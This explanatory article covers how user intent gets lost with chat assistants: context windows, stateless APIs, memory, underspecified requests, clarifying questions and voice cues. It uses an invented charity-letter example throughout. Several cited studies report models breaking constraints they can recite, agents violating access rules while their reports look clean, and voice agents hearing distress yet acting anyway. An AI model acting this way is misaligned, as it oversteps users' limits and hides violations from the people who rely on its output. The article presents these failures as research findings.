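# Information loss in human-AI interaction: unstated intent, forgotten context and corrections that do not last

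## What a chat assistant receives and what it keeps

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is an application built around a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece in response to the text it receives. Information loss means that something a person wanted stops affecting what the assistant does. It can happen when the person puts the intention into words, or later, as the application keeps those words through a conversation, shortens the conversation if it grows long, and may carry parts of it into another one days later. These failures look alike to the user, who sees the assistant do the wrong thing, but they have different causes and remedies. Telling them apart starts with knowing what the model receives.

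In an invented example, Amina runs a small charity and uses an assistant that writes its monthly letter and can send it from the charity's email account. Her first message contains the month's news and a rule that the assistant must show her every draft before sending it. The first draft is addressed to "our donors". The charity has members, who pay a subscription and vote at the annual meeting, so she types "members, not donors", and the next draft has the right word. She expects both the rule and the correction to hold this month and next.

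### What happens when she presses "send"

The application joins several texts into one sequence. The sequence starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever built the application. It continues with any notes from earlier conversations, every earlier message between Amina and the assistant in the present conversation, and the message she has just typed. Software splits all of this into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. In an example from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, and the digit 2 is number 17 both times. Special tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. In gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download, the token that opens a message is number 200006. Other models have their own formats.

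The labels also determine which instructions take priority. When instructions conflict, gpt-oss models should put the application's above the user's, and OpenAI describes the same order for its API, the interface through which other programs call its models. So if the system prompt included an instruction to send finished letters at once, it would override Amina's approval rule, and she would probably never find out why her rule wasn't followed, because users rarely get to read the system prompt. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session with the coding assistant Claude Code, the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, loads before everything else and stays hidden.

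The model turns the sequence into a reply and keeps nothing of the exchange afterward. Engineers call such a system stateless. With each call, the application must resend everything the model is to use. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless and says that the earlier assistant messages in the history don't have to come from Claude. A developer can make them up. The model has no record of its own to check them against, so if the application cut Amina's correction out of the transcript, the next reply would follow from the cut version.

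Providers offer to store the transcript. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and also has conversation objects that last longer. Google's *Interactions API*, the interface to the Gemini models, keeps responses for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. Anthropic has a trial feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request. With stored history, the provider rather than the application adds the earlier conversation to each new call, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input.

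Google's stored history covers only inputs and outputs, so application developers have to send the system instruction again with every call. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes the same behaviour for its "instructions" field when a call continues from a stored response. Suppose a developer moves Amina's approval rule out of the chat and into that field, reasonably expecting it to carry more weight there, but sends it only with the first call. From the second call on, the model doesn't have the rule, even though her transcript looks complete.

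Resending everything works only while it fits in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The reply has to fit in it too. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window is a million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. Anthropic's lesson for ordinary users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, estimates that a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Amina will never type that much, but documents, images, search results and the descriptions of the assistant's tools also count. A session (one conversation with an assistant, from its first message until the user starts a new one) can therefore fill up with material she never looks at.

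When a session grows too long for the model to take in, some chat applications drop the oldest text first, which in Amina's session is the message with the approval rule. Others use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. A developer who sends too much text directly to Anthropic's API gets an error message, so the failure is visible.

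Many models write out some reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning may be removed from the history even when there is plenty of room for it. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to drop it once the final answer is out, except around tool calls. Anthropic's API strips it for older Claude models and keeps it for recent ones. If a model worked out in its reasoning that "members" should also apply to the subject line, but the reply didn't mention this, the model may have to work it out again in a later call.

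### Where information can sit

A reply depends on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these weights, and they enable an assistant to write a passable charity letter with no instructions. They also lead it to write "donors", presumably the more likely word in such letters. Ordinary use, including Amina's correction, does not change them. A company may later train a model on users' feedback, but that is a separate process, and OpenAI says it does not train on what developers send through its API without their explicit consent.

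An application can keep a memory store outside the model and the current session. The store contains text about a user or project, which the application supplies to the model in later sessions. The application can also load an instruction file, which contains standing instructions written by people or by the assistant, at the start of each session.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long information lasts there |
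|---|---|---|
| The user's head | The user | Until she forgets it or changes her mind |
| The current context | The user, the application and the model, whose replies become part of it | One call; the application normally rebuilds it for the next, until the session ends or the window is full |
| A summary of earlier messages | Usually a model, when the application asks for one | The rest of the session, or until another summary replaces it |
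| A memory store or instruction file | The assistant, the user or the developer, depending on the product | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it |
| The weights | The company that trains the model | As long as the application uses that model |

Only the context and the weights directly affect a reply. Everything else in the table has to enter the context first. A note in a memory store, for example, has no effect until the application copies it in, which in Anthropic's products happens before the user's first message. So when Amina opens a new session next month, her correction reaches the model only if a person or program saved it and the application loaded the note. Otherwise the assistant has only her new message, a system prompt written by people who don't know her charity, and the same weights that produced "donors" the first time.

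### What a later step cannot restore

*Intent Signal Theory* (2026), a theoretical framework for prompting, treats an interaction as a chain from the user's unobservable intention to the prompt to the output. In this framework, any link may lose information, and the model's prior expectations may partly compensate for the loss. Information theory sets a precise limit on this compensation, however capable the model is.

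Let X be what Amina wants, Y the text that reaches the model, and Z what the assistant does. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about X from seeing Y. It is zero when Y has nothing to do with X. Writing X→Y→Z means that Z depends on X only by way of Y. Whenever that holds, so does the data-processing inequality:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, no processing of Y can add information about X. The proof is short enough to give in full, and Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides from an information theory course at Duke University, does it by splitting up the information that Y and Z together provide about X in two ways:

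Counting Y first: I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Counting Z first: I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The bar means "for someone who already has". The last term of the first line is zero because Z adds nothing about X for someone who already has Y. Both lines give the same total, so I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). No term can be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to language models and shows that no model's output can carry more information about the right answer than its input does. If the input leaves out what the answer depends on, a larger model has the same limit.

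The inequality allows for processing that loses nothing important. In Xie's example of a bent coin, the number of heads in a run of tosses contains as much information about the coin's bias as the full sequence, so one can throw the sequence away. Likewise, a two-line summary of Amina's session, "show drafts before sending" and "write members", would keep both of her wishes while discarding a hundred messages.

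Information is lost when different messages are reduced to the same text. Suppose the summary is "The user wants a monthly letter to the charity's supporters." It would be the same whether or not the charity had donors, and whether or not the manager wanted to see letters before they went out. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes this convergence as the destruction of information, and notes that a later step can generate new information, but not information about the earlier message.

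The assistant can still guess, and may be right. Suppose nine in ten people who ask for such a letter want to see it before it goes out (an invented figure). With nothing else to go on, the best guess about any one of them is the most common answer, as Xie's slides also show, and an assistant that always asks first will be right nine times in ten. Amina gets her draft to approve and notices nothing, but the assistant still lacks the information about what she wanted and would have treated the tenth person the same way. Guessing works less well for her correction. General knowledge about charity letters suggests "donors", as it did in the first draft, so the best available guess repeats the mistake she has already corrected.

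The last step in a chain of models seems to recover little by itself. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models retold a text 100 times in a chain, and the model at the end then had to present the result to a human reader. With this last step, the average number of surviving elements went from 8.7 to 8.8.

The inequality applies only when Z depends on X solely through Y. If an assistant opens last year's letters and finds "Dear members", or asks Amina, it has a second source of information about what she wants, and the inequality no longer limits what it can learn.

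### Absent, or present and ignored

In the cases so far, the text the model received lacked the relevant information. But the assistant can also send the letter when Amina's rule is in the context word for word. Retention is whether information is still present in what the model receives, and compliance is whether the model acts on it.

Kruthof (2026), in *Models Recall What They Violate*, tested recall of constraints separately from compliance with them. He wrote 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, and had seven models develop proposals over six turns while scripted user messages pushed for more ("make it more novel", "add one more component"). The brief stayed in the context throughout. After each of the first five turns, he copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints in the copy, so that the exchange could not influence the real conversation.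 Restatements in the multi-turn runs were 97.3% accurate on average, but the proposals still broke or stretched the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs in which the model restated the brief correctly but failed to comply with it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, those percentages ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. About nine in ten of the failures found by the Opus judge were constraints that the proposal had stretched rather than plainly broken. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those under pressure. The claim that models depart from constraints they can recite seems well supported, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and on who is judging.

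*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) used a similar split on ordinary standing instructions, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. The benchmark is small, and 47 of the failures came from a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without that model the figure is 27 of 32 (84.4%), so the pattern remains, but it rests on few cases.

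What is worth trying depends on whether the approval rule is missing or ignored. If it has dropped out of the context, it has to be supplied again, by Amina or from a saved copy. If it is still there but the assistant ignores it, Zhu and Yuan point out that longer context windows and better memory do not directly address the failure. Amina can get a rough idea of which problem she has by asking the assistant what rules it is working under. Unlike the researchers, she is asking inside the real conversation, so if the rule is still there, the answer also repeats it at the end of the context, and that alone may make the next draft more likely to follow it.

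Correct behaviour is also weak evidence that a correction has lasted. Zhu and Yuan's scoring allows for the reverse case, in which a model follows a rule it cannot state. If Amina's next letter opens with "Dear members", the correction may have lasted, or the model may have picked up the word from an old newsletter she attached.

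## Stating a request: what people leave out

Amina's correction, "members, not donors", supplied a fact that she knew but had left out of her first message. A request is underspecified when it leaves open something that matters to the person making it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. For example, a letter to donors and a letter to members are both valid answers to "write our monthly letter".

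### Why people leave things out

People who work together leave most things unsaid. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share their common ground, and argues that two people can't even begin to coordinate without assuming a vast amount of it. They also have to update it moment by moment, partly through nods and tone of voice, which are missing from typed messages. If Amina asked her deputy to write the letter, it would be odd, even a little insulting, to explain that the charity has members. She brings the same habit to the assistant, which has none of the deputy's experience of the charity. Its fluent reply probably makes this worse, because a new colleague who wrote that well would usually know the charity.

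Shared background explains only some of what people leave out. Subramonyam and colleagues' *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) describes a "gulf of envisioning", the difficulty of formulating an intention so that a language model produces the response one wants. It divides this into a capability gap (what can the model do?), an instruction gap (how do I say what I need?) and an intentionality gap (what should I expect, and how will I judge it?). Amina doesn't know whether the assistant can open last year's letters, so she doesn't know whether to describe them. She also won't know whether the letter should mention the leaking roof until she reads a paragraph about it. Models have since become much better at interpreting loose instructions, but that doesn't help with a decision she hasn't made.

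In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people add to a question after seeing an answer. Three junior researchers spent two weeks putting their own questions to a deep research agent, a system that searches in many steps and writes a report with citations. When a report fell short, they rewrote the question and submitted it again. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final versions, the final version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope (the period, place or population), 37% a precise technical term and 33% a preference about the answer. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because people can't use a term they haven't learned. The sample is tiny and includes only questions whose first report fell short.

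### Goals, context and constraints

The effect of an omission depends on whether the missing part is the goal, the context or a constraint. The goal is the result the person wants, including how to tell that it's finished. Context is what the assistant needs to get there, such as the right files, people and sources. Constraints cover what the assistant may do, what needs approval and what it must leave alone. Amina's rule about drafts is a side constraint, which is a user's standing rule about how a task is done.

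Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested the goal, context and constraints of a request separately. They wrote a complete request for each of 48 tasks, such as finding meeting slots or setting permissions on a shared folder. They then made six weaker versions of each request, in which one of the three elements was either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (two from the DeepSeek V4 family, two from GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and carry out its tool calls. With three runs per combination, there were 20,160 runs in total. They scored completion and compliance separately against the complete request, even when the agent had never received the rule being checked.

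| Request | Completed the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Tokens (thousands) | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 15.6% |
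| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context cut completion by about 51 points and also raised token use by 66,600 per run, probably because agents spent effort finding and comparing sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points.

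Two features of the design inflate these figures. When the goal was missing, nearly a third of runs stopped to ask a question. Nobody answered, so these runs counted as incomplete, and some of the 57.2 points therefore reflects sensible caution. The missing-constraint versions also did more than omit a rule. In the meeting task, the complete request includes a ban on opening protected profiles. The weakened version drops the ban, removes the warnings from the tool descriptions and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful", so an agent that opens the profile is following its instructions. The 73 points therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which agents break ordinary unspoken rules.

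The direction of the result is still informative because a missing constraint is hard to notice. If a request leaves out the goal, the work stops or the wrong thing comes back, and if it leaves out context, the assistant takes longer or uses an odd source. But the result can look perfect when a constraint is missing. In one AM-Bench task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on website access logs twelve times, under complete and ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were identical to the last byte, although five came from runs that had broken the access rules, and the violations were visible only in the action logs.

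An agent has little reason to ask, either, since nothing blocks its next step. Huang and colleagues estimated how much its questions could have helped, replacing the outcome of each run that asked with the average outcome of the same model and harness on the complete request. The gain then comes down to a product:

gain in success = share of runs that asked × average improvement in those runs

For missing goals, that is 31.8% × 75.5 points, or about 24 points. For missing constraints, it is 4.9% × 64.8 points, or about 3 points. A good answer would have helped in both cases, but the agents hardly ever asked about missing constraints. If Amina had left out her approval rule, the assistant might well have written a decent letter and sent it, and she would have first noticed the problem when a member replied.

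### Which missing details cost most

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 first messages from developers to coding agents with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two standard tests of such agents. In 88% of the real messages, the developer stated the problem and added little or nothing else, as in the paper's illustration, "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the test problems were that bare. The real messages weren't especially short, averaging 1,427 characters, but they rarely included what the developer wanted to happen instead, or why.

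Kim and colleagues produced several versions of 381 test problems, keeping the task and the correct fix the same. With realistic requests, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models, and six of the seven cost slightly more to run. They also tested four of the models with one item removed at a time. For bug fixes, leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the solve rate by 8.0 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the software environment and the remaining extras lowered it by 1.8 points altogether. For new features, leaving out the motivation lowered the solve rate by 3.4 points, although only one model showed a clear drop by itself. Casual wording made no consistent difference.

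A plausible explanation is that an agent can look up a software version but not what the developer would accept as fixed. The study left out the strongest current coding models, and its agents couldn't ask questions, so the losses may be larger or smaller in other settings. Even so, a developer can follow the advice by writing one sentence.

Leaving scope or terminology out of research questions harmed the answers more than leaving out preferences. Wen and colleagues removed these details from questions in three existing tests and gave the original and shortened versions to three agents. One question concerned inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention the surgery, the answer shifted to bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the original question needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, removing all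 three kinds of detail cut scores by 26% to 65%, but the cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before. A reader who checked every citation could therefore miss that the answer addressed a different question.

### When the assistant fills the gap silently

These research agents usually answered as if nothing were missing. With all the details removed, the two agents built on smaller specialised models, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked for clarification in at most 2% of runs. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13% to 18%, depending on the test. Agents stated an assumption and carried on in 6% to 51% of runs, and answered as if the question were complete in the remaining 48% to 93%. When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs. The system prompt hadn't warned the agents that questions might be incomplete, and they might ask more often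 if an application did warn them.

A model can correctly guess what a user left out without asking. Yang and colleagues checked 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, and in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on conditional requirements such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%).

These guesses were sensitive to changes in the model and the prompt. When the model changed to another version, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Rewording the prompt also changed the results, with more than twice as much variation for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but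 unstated requirements still depend on a model's defaults. If Amina's assistant shows her drafts only because its current model tends to, an update can end that even if her instructions stay the same.

Writing down every requirement doesn't solve the problem of unstated intent, at least with the models Yang and colleagues tested. Performance fell by as much as 19% as the researchers put more requirements into one prompt. Much of the extra text would also have been unnecessary, since the models already met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told. Newer models can probably handle more requirements, but users still have to write them down.

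### When to ask and when to assume

An assistant that does notice a gap should compare the value of an answer with the cost of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a calculation: the expected benefit of acting after a question, less the cost of the question, against the expected benefit of acting now. Acting at once can be best if the assistant is certain enough or if the user can easily correct it afterwards. In the simplest case, where the answer settles the matter, let p be the chance that the best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Asking is then worthwhile when

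pL > c

Whether an assistant should ask a question can depend less on how sure it is of the answer than on whether the user can undo a mistake. Suppose answering a question takes Amina half a minute (all the numbers here are invented). The assistant is only 50% sure about the greeting, but she can fix a wrong one in a draft in 20 seconds. The expected loss from guessing is 10 seconds, so the assistant should write the draft without asking. It is 90% sure that she doesn't mind the letter going out before she sees it, but if she does mind, she faces three hours of apologies. The expected loss is then 18 minutes, so it should ask before sending.

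The calculation needs an estimate of p, and an assistant that hasn't noticed something is missing from the request effectively sets p to zero. A fixed rule to ask before irreversible actions is therefore safer than relying on the assistant's sense of doubt.

It also matters who has the answer. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), on assistants for patients, proposes choosing the response according to who can reliably resolve the uncertainty. The best response may be to give the patient a criterion she can check herself, or to bring in someone else. Amina can tell the assistant who the letter is for, but if it asked about the limits of her email software, she would have to look them up.

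| What the assistant does | When it makes sense | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the answer | The answer is in files or sources it may open | Waiting, a larger bill, and sometimes the wrong source |
| Asks before going on | A wrong guess would be hard to undo, and the user can answer | An interruption, and possibly less careful checking afterwards |
| States an assumption and goes on | The result is a draft, or otherwise easy to change | Reading the assumption, and some rework if it's wrong |
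| Stops and refers the matter to someone else | Neither the user nor the assistant can settle it | Delay |

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports an experiment with an agent that prepares engineering design problems from written briefs. The agent asked 45 questions about tasks whose briefs were already complete. Limiting it to questions about items it had itself marked as assumed eliminated those 45 questions, but also lost three correct outcomes because the agent didn't ask about items it had marked.

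A less obvious drawback of clarifying questions is that people who answer them may check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half of them answered two clarifying questions in each scenario before seeing a recommendation. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to miss a violation in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The recommendations also followed the preferences people had just given, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a more personal answer. Either way, Amina still needs to read the letter, even if the assistant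 has asked her about the greeting.

Clarifying questions can still help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that people using an assistant trained to clarify their intent answered fewer questions, wrote longer replies and got better results. A few well-chosen questions seem to help more than many routine ones.

Stating an assumption is usually the polite alternative for drafts, but there is little evidence that it helps. Wen and colleagues found that, for three of the four kinds of incomplete question, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because agents may do so when the gap is large, which is also when the answer suffers most. It does show that stating an assumption at the top of a report doesn't guarantee the quality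 of the rest.

A stated assumption doesn't reliably indicate an error, either. In one set-up of the engineering experiment, the agent noted an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. A person who checked all 24 would catch five errors and miss one. That much checking is reasonable for the design of a machine part but excessive for a newsletter, unless the assistant keeps the list very short.

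### What to write first

Huang and colleagues recommend stating constraints first, then the result, then the inputs. They haven't tested this order as a remedy, but it fits their finding that agents seldom ask about constraints. Combined with the evidence on coding and research requests, it gives a procedure for someone with a minute to spare:

1. Say what the assistant must not do without approval, and what it may not open or change.
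2. Say what the finished result should be and what it is for. For a correction, say what should happen instead.
3. Name the inputs, the scope and any exact terms, or point to a file that contains them.
4. Say which gaps are worth a question, and let the assistant choose on the rest and list its choices.
5. Leave out ordinary formatting unless a draft gets it wrong.

Amina's first request said, more or less, "Here's this month's news. Write our monthly letter, and show me every draft before sending it." Rewritten in that order, it might read:

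> Don't send anything until I've seen the final draft, with its subject line, and replied "send". Don't open the subscription records. Write the October letter to our members. They pay a subscription and vote at the annual meeting, so don't call them donors. The letter's main purpose is to get them to the meeting on the 24th. The news is below. Last month's letter is in the Letters folder; use the same greeting. Ask me if a name or date is unclear. Decide anything else yourself and list those decisions above the draft.

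Her first version already had an approval rule, but "show me every draft before sending it" would let an assistant show her a draft and send it a second later. Under the new wording, the assistant has to wait for her reply before sending. The sentence about the meeting gives the letter a purpose, which the news alone didn't.

### Learning from a draft

A fair objection is that Amina would never have written this, because it hadn't occurred to her that anyone would say "donors" until she saw it on the screen. People often find out what they want by reacting to something, and a form with five headings won't change that. The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues found out what they wanted this way, adding the scope or the proper term when the first answer didn't fit.

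The objection is right about goals, preferences and much of the context. A one-page draft takes a minute to read and can lead her to make decisions that no question would have prompted. The calculation above supports this, since the loss from a wrong guess in a draft is small. She can send the short request and correct the draft, although she then depends on those corrections lasting through the following turns.

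It works less well when the first attempt is hard to check. A long research report takes time to read, and the reader may need to know the subject to notice that it answers a different question. Drafts also influence the people who read them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* cites evidence that writers sometimes revise their own work to fit a machine's suggestions. If the first draft thanks everyone for their generosity, Amina may end up with a fundraising letter she didn't intend to write.

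The objection fails for constraints. Amina can learn from a draft only if she reads it before it is sent. If the assistant sends the letter to the members first, she finds out too late that she wanted to approve it. She therefore has to decide what the assistant may do without her before she sees anything, but she can leave most of the rest until she has a draft to react to.

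## Signals that typed text leaves out

Suppose Amina speaks to the assistant instead of typing. She looks at the new draft, sighs and says, "That's fine, send it." Her deputy, hearing the sigh, would ask what was wrong with the draft, but anyone who had only the words would send the letter. Typed text also leaves out which paragraph she was looking at, what else was on her screen and how long she hesitated. A careful writer could describe some of this, but only if she noticed it.

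### What a voice adds to the words

Prosody includes the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. According to *StressTest* (2025), speakers stress a word to mark a contrast, add emphasis, introduce new information or show what the sentence is about. If Amina says "I want to see the final draft" and stresses "see", she is asking to check it before it goes out. If she stresses "final", she may be telling the assistant to stop showing her earlier drafts.

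Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much information this adds. Let Y be something about the utterance, such as whether it is sarcastic, T its words and A the recording. The recording includes the words, so what it adds to them is

I(Y;A|T) = I(Y;A) − I(Y;T)

The researchers trained separate classifiers to predict Y from the recording and from the words, and used their errors to estimate both terms. For a single sentence, the recording added 0.20 bits to what the words conveyed about sarcasm, 0.46 bits about emotion and 0.38 bits about whether the sentence was a question. Half of the sarcasm clips, which came from television comedies, were sarcastic, so knowing for certain whether a clip was sarcastic would provide 1 bit. The words provided about 0.02 bits of that and the recording about 0.22. That is over ten times as much, but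 it still leaves most of the uncertainty.

These figures probably overstate what a typist loses. Yadavalli and colleagues removed the question marks, which a typist would normally include, and their text classifiers used GPT-2, a model from 2019, with no earlier conversation as context. Context can supply much of the missing information. In *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read a written conversation and picked the word a speaker would stress in 88.1% of cases, or 76.1% on the strictest measure. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) found that prosody in audiobooks partly repeats information in the words. Meaning is harder to recover from text when the voice contradicts the words, as with Amina's "fine".

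### Transcribing speech or taking in the audio

In many voice assistants, one program transcribes the speech and a text model reads the transcript. Because of the data-processing inequality, the text model can't recover a sigh that the transcript omits. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) tested phone agents and found that transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper left out a second voice on the line in 35 of 36 cases and background sounds in 11 of 13.

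Other models take in the audio directly, but they don't necessarily use what a transcript would lose. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with cascades, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. Three of the cascades contained the same language model as the audio model they were compared with. At detecting sarcasm, the strongest cascade was right 60.0% of the time, while three openly available audio models scored between 52.8% and 61.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1%. At recognising emotion, Gemini and the cascade were almost level (51.9% and 51.8%). When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, and the cascade's fell by 2.6.

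Those models are now old, but Mangla's test includes systems from September 2026. It has 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same while the sound, and with it the right action, changes. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Mangla ran each system on the recording and, where possible, on an exact transcript, and then subtracted the difference that the same switch made to a cascade:

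gain from audio = (score on audio − score on transcript) − (the same difference for the cascade)

Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 showed a clear gain. Only one of the seven commercial systems built for live conversation showed one. When a call required a protective step, the 28 systems in the full study carried out the routine request instead 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the cascade. They took an unnecessary protective step on 12% of ordinary calls, compared with 15% for the cascade. Direct audio therefore helps, but the typical system still relies mainly on the words.

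### Detecting a cue and acting on it

The best systems usually detect the cue. All four leading systems in Mangla's test identified the medical monitor when asked what they could hear, but three still scheduled the disconnection. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise their average score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) found the same gap in four commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the systems played an emergency dispatcher and a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong, all four ended the call in every run. When asked, three of the four could reliably tell that the caller sounded distressed. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examined four smaller models. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, the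 researchers could read the correct tone from the model's internal state, but in seven of the eleven the model used the audio less than it used a written description of the tone. Editing that internal state pushed answers towards the tone the researchers chose, but didn't reliably make them correct.

Audio models seem to use emotional cues more easily when they can compare two conversations. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) had models judge a voice assistant's replies in conversations with the same words but different emotions. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 55% and 65% when it judged one conversation at a time, and between 84% and 91% when it compared two.

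A written rule helps too. On emotional calls in Mangla's test, the leading systems beat the words-only cascade by 0.33 when their instructions explained how to respond to such a voice, and had no advantage otherwise. On calls that had originally lacked a rule, adding both a rule and a written description of the caller's voice raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's share of correct actions from 0.40 to 0.83. The description came from the script used to generate the speech, so it was better than any the model would have produced. General instructions are less dependable. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress, most began to question a bank transfer approved in a frightened voice, but the dispatcher still hung up in 19 of the 20 emergency calls.

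*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to Amina's sigh. A simulated user looks for something, such as a flight, but leaves three needs out of the first request. When the assistant suggests an option that doesn't meet one of the less important needs, the user says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. Two audio models chose the best option in 14.3% of cases from the transcript alone and 15.1% with the audio added. When the same models first wrote down whether the user seemed satisfied and then used that note, the figure rose to 39.6%.

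The user's hesitation shows that something is wrong, but not what. It is useful because it prompts another question. When five text models received the user's true state, the share of conversations in which they settled too early on a poor option fell from 69.7% to 26.7%, and their success rate rose by 36.8 points. The same information added only 6.3 points when the user stated the objection in words ("though I'd prefer to travel during the day").

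All of these studies used mostly or entirely synthetic speech, apart from the recordings that Peng and Nuchged tested. Bartelds and colleagues ran each condition in their calls only five times, and Liu and colleagues' audio models were small and dated. Mangla worked alone, and the automated judge that admitted most of the clips matched human judgments on only a third of the 61 clips used to check it. Some of the "right" actions are debatable. The exact percentages may not hold up, but the gap between detecting a cue and acting on it appears with several methods, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one method.

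Someone typing decides when a message is complete, but in live speech the assistant also has to judge when to act. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. If Amina says "Send it... no, wait, the date's wrong", an assistant that acts on the first two words has crossed that boundary too early.

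### Pointing at part of a letter

Sitting beside her deputy, Amina could point to a sentence and say "make this warmer". In a text box, she has to write "the second sentence of the third paragraph" or copy the sentence into her message. Direct manipulation means selecting, dragging or marking something instead of describing it. DirectGPT, a research prototype from 2024, added this to ChatGPT by turning users' actions on text, code and images into prompts.

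Selecting a passage shows the AI where to make a change, but a request to make it "warmer" is still vague. Selection is most useful when something is easy to point to but tedious to describe, such as one of six similar paragraphs or the corner of a picture. Typed text also leaves out what is on the user's screen. If someone has last year's letter open and types "like this one", the AI can understand the request only if the application also sends it the letter.

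### How many bits feedback can carry

If a person can respond to a draft in N ways, the response carries at most log₂ N bits. This gives an upper bound for each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Possible responses | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choosing one of four drafts | 4 | 2 bits |
| Selecting one continuous passage in a 200-word letter | 20,100 | 14.3 bits |
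| Replacing one of 200 words with one of 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 20.9 bits |

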